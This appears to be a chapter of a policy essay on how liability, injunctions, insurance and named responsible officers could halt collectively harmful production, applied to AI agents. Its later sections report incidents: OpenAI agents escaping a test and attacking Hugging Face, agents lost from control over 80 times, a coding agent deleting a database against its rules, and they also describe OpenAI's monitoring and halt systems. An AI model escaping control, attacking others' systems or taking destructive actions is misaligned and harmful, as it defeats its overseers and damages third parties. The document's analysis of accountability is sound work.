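The boards would have more reason to stop pumping if they also had to pay for the wells. Suppose a single quarry earns $2 million a year by pumping, and each year of pumping has a 5% chance of ruining wells worth $100 million. If the quarry always has to pay for the damage, another year of pumping costs it $5 million on average. Its directors should then stop pumping, even if no official tells them to.

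This works only if damages cover the harm. If households sue and collect only one time in four, the average bill falls to $1.25 million and pumping is profitable again. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should then multiply the award by four, so that the average bill matches the average harm.

Liability is attractive because nobody outside the company has to work out when it should stop. The company already knows its own profits and pumps, and the threat of having to pay damages gives it a reason to use what it knows.

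### Ten companies and one bill

The reasoning changes when ten companies cause the harm together. Suppose any one of them could build a pipeline for $15 million that brings 20 units of river water into the region each year, enough to close the gap and save wells worth $100 million. If the wells fail, a court will split the loss equally, so each company will pay $10 million. A company that builds the pipeline alone would spend $15 million to save $10 million, so none of them builds it. If each company expected to pay the full $100 million, each would have reason to build the pipeline.

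Bengt Holmström explained the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which is about partners who share what they produce. For damages, his argument runs as follows:

1. A company keeps spending on precautions as long as another dollar saves it at least a dollar in damages.
2. So it spends the right amount only if every extra dollar of harm costs it a full dollar.
3. The same is true of all ten companies, so together they would have to pay ten dollars for each dollar of harm.
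4. If they pay only what the households lose, their shares add up to one dollar. At least nine of them then pay less than a dollar and take too little care.

Holmström proposed bringing in an outsider, so that the partners' payments no longer have to match the result. In the dry region, the state could fine each company $100 million if the wells failed, give the households $100 million and keep the other $900 million. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984 that such an outsider profits when the team fails. A treasury that stood to collect $900 million might therefore neglect to protect the wells.

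An older legal rule, joint and several liability, lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the people who caused it. The victim can collect only once, and a company that pays everything can usually make the others repay their shares, so the rule gives companies less reason to build the pipeline than it might seem. Its main effect is to protect the households when some of the companies have no money.

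| Rule | Each solvent company's expected bill | Would it build the pipeline alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own tenth | $10 million | No |
| Joint and several, all ten can pay | $10 million | No |
| Joint and several, only four can pay | $25 million | Yes |
| Each pays the whole loss | $100 million | Yes |

Oddly, the pipeline becomes worth building for the solvent companies once six of the others are broke.

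Even in the last row, each company would prefer that another one built the pipeline. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, and with these figures the formula gives a 12% chance that nobody builds it. The companies could also agree to pay $1.5 million each, which would be worth it even if each were liable for only a tenth of the loss. Ten boards could probably agree to that, and a shared pipeline would be much less of a problem under competition law than a joint cut in output. Agreement would be harder to reach among thousands of automated companies in dozens of countries.

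A better rule makes only careless companies pay. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in *Sharing Damages among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) that a rule of this kind can lead every member of a group to take proper care, while simply dividing up the loss does not. Suppose the court treats 10 units a year as reasonable and divides the damages among the companies that pumped more. A company that cuts from 12 units to 10 gives up about $330,000 a year, or $6.7 million over 20 years, and avoids a bill of at least $10 million. Cutting back therefore saves it money whether or not the other nine do the same.

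The 20-year delay weakens this result. At 5% interest, $10 million due in 20 years costs only $3.8 million today, less than the lost profits of just over $4 million. The company would therefore keep pumping unless it expected to pay more than a tenth of the loss. The directors who made the choice would also probably have retired by the time the payment was due.

The rule also needs somebody to decide that 10 units is reasonable and announce it before the wells fail. Nobody in the region has the job of working out that figure by dividing 100 by ten. Every company there holds a permit for at least 12 units. A permit doesn't always protect a company from a negligence claim, but a judge would hesitate to call a company careless for doing what the water office had approved.

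### Companies and owners that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities. A quarry worth $12 million will not spend $15 million on a pipeline, even if it is liable for the full $100 million in harm. A rule that exempts careful companies from liability works better here, because cutting back costs the quarry less than bankruptcy would.

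Owners can limit what they pay for harm by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. In the extreme case Critch describes, where a production web causes human extinction, no company could pay for the harm and no one would be alive to sue.

Limited liability protects the owners as well. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay the damages a company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. The saver who owns 500 of the company's 10 million shares would owe at most $5,000, even if the company were liable for the whole $100 million and had nothing left. Her part of the profits from pumping is $100 a year, so she might vote for directors who would pump less. But collecting $5,000 each from thousands of savers would be slow, and foreign owners might never pay.

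Compulsory insurance is the more usual answer. The insurer has the money to pay claims, and it can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. A single insurer that covered all ten companies would owe the whole $100 million, so it would be willing to pay for the pipeline itself or refuse cover to any company that pumped more than 10 units. No other business in the region would have a financial interest in the total. If the ten companies used ten insurers, each insurer would owe $10 million and the problem would return.

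American nuclear power has a version of the shared insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects its members. Their main motive, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), was that another accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would bear any costs above the cap.

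The largest AI risks may be uninsurable. Four nonprofit groups filed a lawsuit in November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), that cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The groups say Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

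Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, courts should charge it for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident of the same kind happens. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an average cost of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the near miss would cost the developer $200,000 on average. To charge it for the $100 million as well, a court would have to add $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the near miss occurred.

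Weil acknowledges that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so courts or a legislature would have to change that rule. The award in this example is also 500 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of 145 times the loss and said that awards above nine times would rarely be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A slow harm might produce no near miss, although the failure of one household's well 15 years early would be a useful warning.

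### Evidence that liability changes conduct

Two studies of laws that reduced people's liability suggest that the basic mechanism is real. The first, *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021) by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, covers New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Bankers who had married earlier could still lose their wives' money to creditors.

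Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more against their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep renewing bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later could have differed in other ways, but the effect was strongest where the wives were rich, as one would expect if the protected money was the cause. The extra risk did not seem to bring more investment to the surrounding counties.

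In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied how pollution changed after a 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after its subsidiary. The decision mattered most in the parts of the country where courts had held parents liable more readily. Subsidiaries there then released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution than comparable ones elsewhere. They did not produce more goods, but they invested less in equipment that reduces pollution. Subsidiaries closer to insolvency seem to have driven the increase.

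These effects are real, though smaller than a halt, and they concern harms that one bank or plant could cause alone. Neither study tests whether liability restrains companies that cause harm only in combination, a case in which Holmström's argument predicts it will do much less.

Liability has occasionally helped to stop production. The aircraft maker Cessna gave up small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It restarted in the 1990s, after Congress had barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Sales had collapsed before 1986, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. The episode also shows that an industry facing such lawsuits can ask the legislature for protection from them.

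### Suing the software itself

If an AI agent has no traceable owner, there may be no company to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it harms someone, the court cannot find anyone to hold responsible.

Leibo and colleagues take their solution from shipping. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues likewise treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed. For example, an AI agent could have a duty to pay for damage but no right to vote. A court could then seize its money or order the "arrest"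 of its software.

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested something similar, legal personhood for AI and robots, but the proposal never reached the European Commission's agenda (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025, *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*). It was unclear what rights and duties these new legal persons would have.

Personhood makes most sense for the ownerless agent, because otherwise there is nothing to collect. For the gravel order it would make things worse. If the quarry's scheduling agent were a legal person with $50,000 in its account, the households could collect $50,000, and the quarry could argue that the debt was the agent's and not its own. Akey and Appel studied the same arrangement, with a subsidiary in place of the software. Personhood would also split the same loss among hundreds of agents instead of ten companies, so each would have even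 less reason to prevent it. Another weakness of the comparison with ships is that a ship is in only one harbour at a time, whereas an agent's operator could start another copy elsewhere.

### The law on AI agents at the end of 2026

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a product must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes either point too difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is probably true. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of them.

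The directive would help a person injured by a faulty agent, and it makes it easier to trace a fault through a chain of suppliers. It would do little for the households, because the agents that bought and sold the gravel worked properly. If a product works safely for its users, it is hard to call it defective just because ten companies use it.

The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on each member state's own laws.

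The United States has no general law on AI liability. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the law assumes one developer, one user and one system. When three companies' agents cause harm together, each company can still blame another company's AI.

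The older rules don't fit well either. Courts can hold whoever assembles a product responsible for its parts, but in a chain of agents the software may choose the parts while it runs. An employer is liable for what an employee does on its authority, but no person may have authorised this particular combination of agents. Courts can also divide a loss among several wrongdoers if they can see what each one contributed, but most chains of agents keep no record of what passed between them.

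Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handover and a verifiable identity for every agent, and she wants legislators to specify who pays for harm. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is mainly responsible. This would work for a single bad outcome, such as a forged invoice. The gravel order also had a coordinating agent, but that agent was responsible for a hundredth of a unit of water, and no agent coordinated the 120.

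Custers and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof by making everyone involved liable unless they prove they had no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability, for example for people who fail to report a problem they could not have solved. The broker's engineer could not have saved the wells, but she could be liable because she noticed where the orders went and told nobody. Custers and colleagues admit their proposal may discourage innovation and leave some gaps. It would also be a large change in common-law countries such as the United States, where people generally have no legal duty to prevent a harm they didn't help cause.

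Courts have so far dealt mostly with simpler cases. One court let job applicants sue Workday, which sells software that screens applications, on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's view that disputes between several vendors' agents are coming but have not fully arrived.

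The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is taking a position similar to AB 316's. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that had followed its instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson sees talk of "rogue" agents as a way for companies to avoid liability. Ferguson added that when companies claimed to have lost control of a system, records later showed that it had followed instructions.

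*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The agent broke the written safety rules it had been given, but it used a password-like token that the company had left in a file, and the system did not require confirmation. A company can therefore be at fault for what it let an agent access, whatever instructions it gave the agent.

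Ferguson's statement is not law, as Brinsa notes, and he has acted more cautiously than it suggests. In 2024 he objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a supplier should be held responsible for misuse only if it knew or had reason to know about it. Laws against hacking are even harder to apply to agents. The main federal one applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are badly suited to agents.

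Treating AI agents as tools seems right, and it stops companies from blaming their agents for harm. A quarry is responsible for everything its sales agent does. But if the agent only sold gravel within the terms of a permit, the quarry isn't liable for anything until somebody makes it responsible for its share of the total harm.

### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups are not seeking damages. They want the court to halt a group of competitors with a single order, as an official with power over all ten companies would.

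The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask for an order to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
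- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei estimating a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also list incidents in which agents broke into outside systems. No court had ruled by mid-November.

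This approach avoids several of the difficulties above, because the groups don't have to trace a past loss to one company, and none of the five companies would lose ground to the other four by obeying. But a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. They must also show that the practices are unlawful or unfair, and no statute forbids developing superintelligence. A judge who agreed with them would have to define which models to stop and supervise the order for years. California courts sometimes decline to issue such orders when the question involves complex economic policy. An order also would not bind developers abroad. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing before a disaster happens.

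California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later under the same law and public nuisance law. His case is easier because it concerns something that had already happened. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack foreseeable, since OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

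The state wants a court order, the profits from the practices and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would come to $400,000, although a court could count violations in ways that make the total far larger. The order would matter more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This resembles the director's excuse about the other nine companies, but it is weaker here because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack without anyone else's help.

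It is unclear whether lawsuits have already slowed AI development. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after that filing. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes a pause from 20 September to 1 October to an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

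Companies can also be sued for slowing down together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to hold back development. The nonprofits are also suing all four, claiming that they won't stop.

### Cheap goods and provable harm

In Critch's story, low prices protect the production web from the courts. But the households would sue over their water, and a company cannot reduce what it owes them by showing that housebuilders got cheap gravel.

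Cheap goods matter more when a court decides whether to order a halt. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over its dust and vibration. New York's highest court agreed that the plant was a nuisance but let it keep running as long as the company paid the neighbours for their losses. Those losses came to $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. By that reasoning, the more people depend on a production web, the more likely a court is to order payment instead of a halt.

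Courts have gone further with water. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other main users of an overdrawn aquifer in southern California. The court had a state agency measure how much water the aquifer could safely supply. Nearly all the users then agreed to cut back in proportion. The court imposed the cuts on everybody, including a company that refused, and appointed a supervisor to enforce them. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1949. So a lawsuit can stop overuse across a whole system when somebody brings every user before the same judge and an expert works out how much they can safely use in total. The case took 12 years to settle, a delay the dry region could only just withstand.

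Victims of a production web would find it harder to sue because they might not know whose agents had done what. American courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement that victims identify who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which of about 200 companies had made it. California's Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each maker paying in proportion to its sales. This compensates victims when nobody can trace who caused the harm. But proportional shares also kept the ten companies from building the pipeline.

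Critch's claim holds up better for harms other than losses of property or health. In his story, people leave work with generous pensions, buy whatever they need cheaply and gradually lose their influence over the economy. They cannot sue a company for that, because it has not broken a promise to them, damaged their property or made them ill. They would have a claim once the water and farmland were gone, but by then the companies would be supplying all their food.

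## Making a named person inside the company answerable

Lawsuits usually begin after the harm, but someone inside a company can act much sooner if she has the authority to stop its work and is willing to use it. On the night of 6 July 1988, the managers of two oil platforms in the North Sea had that authority but kept pumping oil while a third platform burned.

### The platforms next to Piper Alpha

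The American company Occidental ran Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Pipelines connected it to Occidental's Claymore platform and Texaco's Tartan platform. At about 22:00 a light liquid fuel leaked from a pump and exploded. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

Oil from Piper Alpha, Claymore and Tartan reached the shore through one line. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain that a valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other two platforms could flow back to the burning one. There it fed a pool of fire that heated the gas pipes. The gas line from Tartan burst at 22:20, after which Piper Alpha could not be saved. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00.

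The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, later went through his report to work out why Claymore took so long.

| Time | On Claymore |
|---|---|
| Just after 22:00 | The manager hears a mayday call. He treats it as a serious emergency but thinks Piper Alpha can control it. |
| 22:15 | His deputy hears about the fire from a nearby ship and asks to shut the oil line. The pressure in the line is steady, so the manager keeps producing. |
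| 22:20 | The deputy asks again. The telephones fail. |
| 22:30 | The deputy has heard that there are people in the water and asks again. The manager expects the fire pumps to cope. |
| About 22:55 | The manager reaches a director on land by satellite. The deputy shouts to him to ask about shutting down, and the director orders it. |
| 23:00 | A gradual shutdown begins. It takes ten minutes. |

Occidental's manual let the manager stop production without the director's permission, and he told the inquiry that his subordinates could have done it too. He also said he had made the decision himself during the last call. But Cullen concluded that the shutdown followed directly from the director's order, and that the manager had not wanted to take responsibility for it.

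He had some reasons to wait. According to the manual, the platform in trouble was supposed to tell the others when to stop, and he said he would have stopped if Piper Alpha's crew had asked. But the first explosion had wrecked their control room, and they soon had to abandon the radio room. In a 1984 accident, nobody on Piper Alpha had asked Claymore to stop, so silence may have seemed normal. Nobody had trained him for the loss of a neighbouring platform. Cullen thought regular exercises would have prevented much of the delay and indecision.

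Stopping sooner would probably have helped, though it is hard to say how much. Cullen thought that if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 22:20, the first gas line would probably have lasted longer. He was less sure of the effect of stopping later. The deputy's first request came only five minutes before the line burst, and a gradual shutdown took ten minutes, so the manager would have had to act on the first mayday call or use the emergency stop, which worked at once but could have caused trouble with Claymore's compressors.

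The most useful time to stop production would have been weeks earlier. A speaker named Rae told a National Academies workshop that Occidental typically shut Piper Alpha for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves. In 1988 the company would not consider this because demand for oil and the income from it were too high, so the crew tested the valves while the platform kept producing. The leak came from a place where the crew had removed one of the valves.

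One of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that every operator be required to have a procedure for stopping production during an emergency on a connected platform if continuing could make it worse. A manager would then not have to wait for a request from people who might be unable to make one. In the dry region, a similar rule would make each quarry cut back when the water table fell below a set level, whether or not the water office had written to it.

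### Authority for everyone and for one person

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Transocean, the rig's owner, had told its workers that any of them could call a halt to work. But in a survey it had commissioned a few weeks earlier, 46% of the rig's crew thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The Coast Guard found that the crew were unsure during the emergency whether the captain or the installation manager was in command.

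The American offshore regulator, BSEE, responded to both problems with a rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone who receives an order to stop work must obey it immediately. Each operator must also name one person with ultimate work authority, and everybody must know who that is at all times. Only that person can decide that the danger has passed and work can resume, and the decision must be recorded in writing.

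Anybody can stop the work, but only one named person can restart it. Naming that person should make it less likely that everyone waits for someone else to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma. On Claymore, the manager and his subordinates could all have stopped production, but the deputy kept asking the manager to do it.

Little evidence exists on how often offshore workers use their authority to stop work. Companies must keep training records and write down decisions to resume work, but the rules do not require them to report how often workers stopped it. The title of a 2018 article by Weber and colleagues in *Safety Science* quotes a worker on the difficulty: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

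Better figures are available for car factories. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that each worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled a cord to signal a problem nearly a dozen times a shift. Typically only one of those pulls stopped the line, because a team leader could usually fix the fault first. Workers probably used the cord so freely because pulling it was routine and caused little disruption. Stopping a platform is far more disruptive, and no one does it a dozen times a day, which is one reason Cullen cared so much about exercises.

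The offshore rule would do little to help the households, because the danger must come from a condition or activity in the workplace, and the quarry's night operator would see a pump running normally within its permit. The rule's definition of imminent danger might otherwise cover a slow decline, since it sets no time limit and includes significant harm to land.

### Two ways for the law to choose a person

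Stop-work rules protect people who call a halt, while other laws punish people who fail to prevent a violation. American and British law differ on who can be punished for that failure.

The American version began with Joseph Dotterweich, president of a small Buffalo company that relabelled and sold other firms' medicines. The company shipped drugs that did not match their labels, and prosecutors charged both it and Dotterweich. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. It reasoned that food and drug law could place the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

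In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this to a much larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted his staff, who told him the local vice president was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned, there were still rodents. The company pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park, who paid a fine of $250.

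Under the responsible-officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that the company broke the law and that the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to do either. The doctrine keeps one of van de Poel and Sand's conditions for having a duty, the power to intervene, but largely drops the requirement that she knew about the violation, because she is expected to find out. The penalties can be harsher than Park's. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, a father and son, whose farms had caused a large salmonella outbreak.

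Britain took a different approach after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give each important function to a named executive. A regulator must approve each executive, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. Banks must also map all these responsibilities and make sure there are no gaps.

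| | Responsible-officer doctrine | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable | Any officer with the authority to prevent or correct the violation | The executive whose written statement covers the area |
| When people learn who she is | When prosecutors charge her | Before anything goes wrong |
| What the authorities must show | The company broke the law and she had that authority | The firm broke a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
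| Worst penalty | A criminal conviction, with up to a year in prison for a first offence | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |

The British approach is better suited to calling a halt because someone knows in advance that doing so is her job. Park, by contrast, could sincerely have believed that the vice president was responsible for dealing with the rodents.

However, regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports 34 investigations and one successful case, in which regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now has open investigations into about 0.02% of senior managers' functions, or one in 5,000. If a manager had a one in 5,000 chance each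 year of receiving Staley's fine, the expected cost would be about £130 a year. The chance is surely higher for managers who do something wrong, and many would fear losing their careers more than paying the fine.

The number of cases may soon rise. Six of 23 new investigations concern only individuals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm adds that regulators admit the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. Howard Kennedy, another law firm, says these investigations mostly concern matters such as suspected fraud, false information and misappropriation, along with failures of personal oversight. Most of these are things people did, but an executive who fails to call a halt has usually done nothing unusual.

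The closest case to a failure to call a halt involves Carlos Abarca, who was chief information officer of TSB when the bank's move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined him £81,620 for not making sure the main supplier was ready.

Deterrence is hard to measure. In a 2020 review by the same authority, nearly all the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour, but they were answering the body that supervises them, and there was no comparison group. Britain has since begun to loosen the rules. Mondaq reports that most of a first set of changes took effect on 24 April 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill before Parliament would remove the more prescriptive requirements from the statute.

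### The top, everyone, or each for her own part

In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens compared four ways of assigning responsibility in an organisation. The organisation itself can answer, the person at the top can answer for everything, all members can answer equally, or each member can answer for her own contribution. Claymore's long delay shows how much the choice matters.

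Holding only the person at the top responsible is simple, because everyone knows whom to ask. But Occidental's chairman could hardly have known that oil was flowing back to Piper Alpha, and if he alone had to answer for it, the manager on Claymore would have had no more reason to stop production. Thompson observes that when political leaders publicly take responsibility for a failure, they usually suffer few consequences, and the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops.

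If everyone on Claymore were equally responsible, the deputy who kept asking for a shutdown would be as much to blame as the manager who kept refusing. That would be unfair to the deputy and would give the next deputy less reason to ask.

Bovens prefers individual responsibility, in which each person answers for what she did and could have done. The manager would answer for the 45 minutes after the first request, whoever wrote the manual for assuming that a burning platform could call its neighbours, and Occidental's managers for never holding an exercise. This takes much more work, and investigators need good records and honest witnesses. Bovens also thinks individual responsibility works only if employees have room to act on their own judgement, including to object or report a problem outside the organisation.

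Thompson gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals, partly because naming them would have split its Republican and Democratic members. Its report described failures without saying who had failed, as in "information was not shared". Thompson argues that a reformer needs to know who withheld what, even if nobody deserves punishment, because otherwise she cannot tell which jobs to redesign.

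Bovens's preferred approach works well for finding individual mistakes, but in the dry region it would reveal little to correct until someone was responsible for the total.

### Putting a person in charge of AI agents

The EU's AI Act tries to do something like this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

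These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even then, nobody would have to oversee the gravel order, because buying and selling gravel is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it were, each company would have to appoint someone to watch its own agent, and each of those people would see a system working properly.

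Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit what each AI agent can access and do, and to divide responsibility clearly among the agents' developers, suppliers and users. It also asks them to require human approval before important or irreversible actions. It warns that people tend to approve whatever a usually reliable system proposes, and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight still works.

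That warning matters because agents are fast. If the quarry's sales agent accepted 2,000 orders a day, a supervisor who spent one minute on each would need more than 33 hours a day. She could review only the largest orders, but she would miss the gravel order that used a hundredth of a unit of water. It would be more useful to have her check one number each week, such as total water use, and to give her the authority to stop the agent when that number was too high.

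British regulators are asking what a senior manager has to do when AI makes more of a firm's decisions. Simmons & Simmons list the FCA's work on this among their main topics for early 2026. The regime could easily cover AI agents, because the named executive is already responsible for an area of the business, regardless of who or what does the work.

### Halts inside AI companies

AI laboratories have done more than most companies to build ways of stopping their own systems. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop the model output of any training or testing job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

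Someone has to notice a problem and decide to act before the 35 seconds begin. Claymore had a faster mechanism, an emergency stop that would have taken effect immediately, but almost an hour passed between the first mayday and the shutdown. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days in July.

OpenAI has also tried to shorten that part. Its monitoring software reads a model's written reasoning and internal activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. That is a lot for a company in a race to give up, which suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously.

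A bigger decision, such as whether to continue training a dangerous model, takes longer and involves more people. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers are in much the same position as Claymore's deputy, who could see the danger and ask for a halt. CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI now thinks the framework needs revision.

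In October 2024, Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Its safety policy at the time had him and the chief executive jointly decide whether safeguards were good enough to proceed. If that meant both had to agree before the company went ahead, either could have stopped it without the other's agreement.

Companies do halt their own work. SecurityWeek reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The pause was partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, so it came after harm had been done.

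### When the named person is a scapegoat

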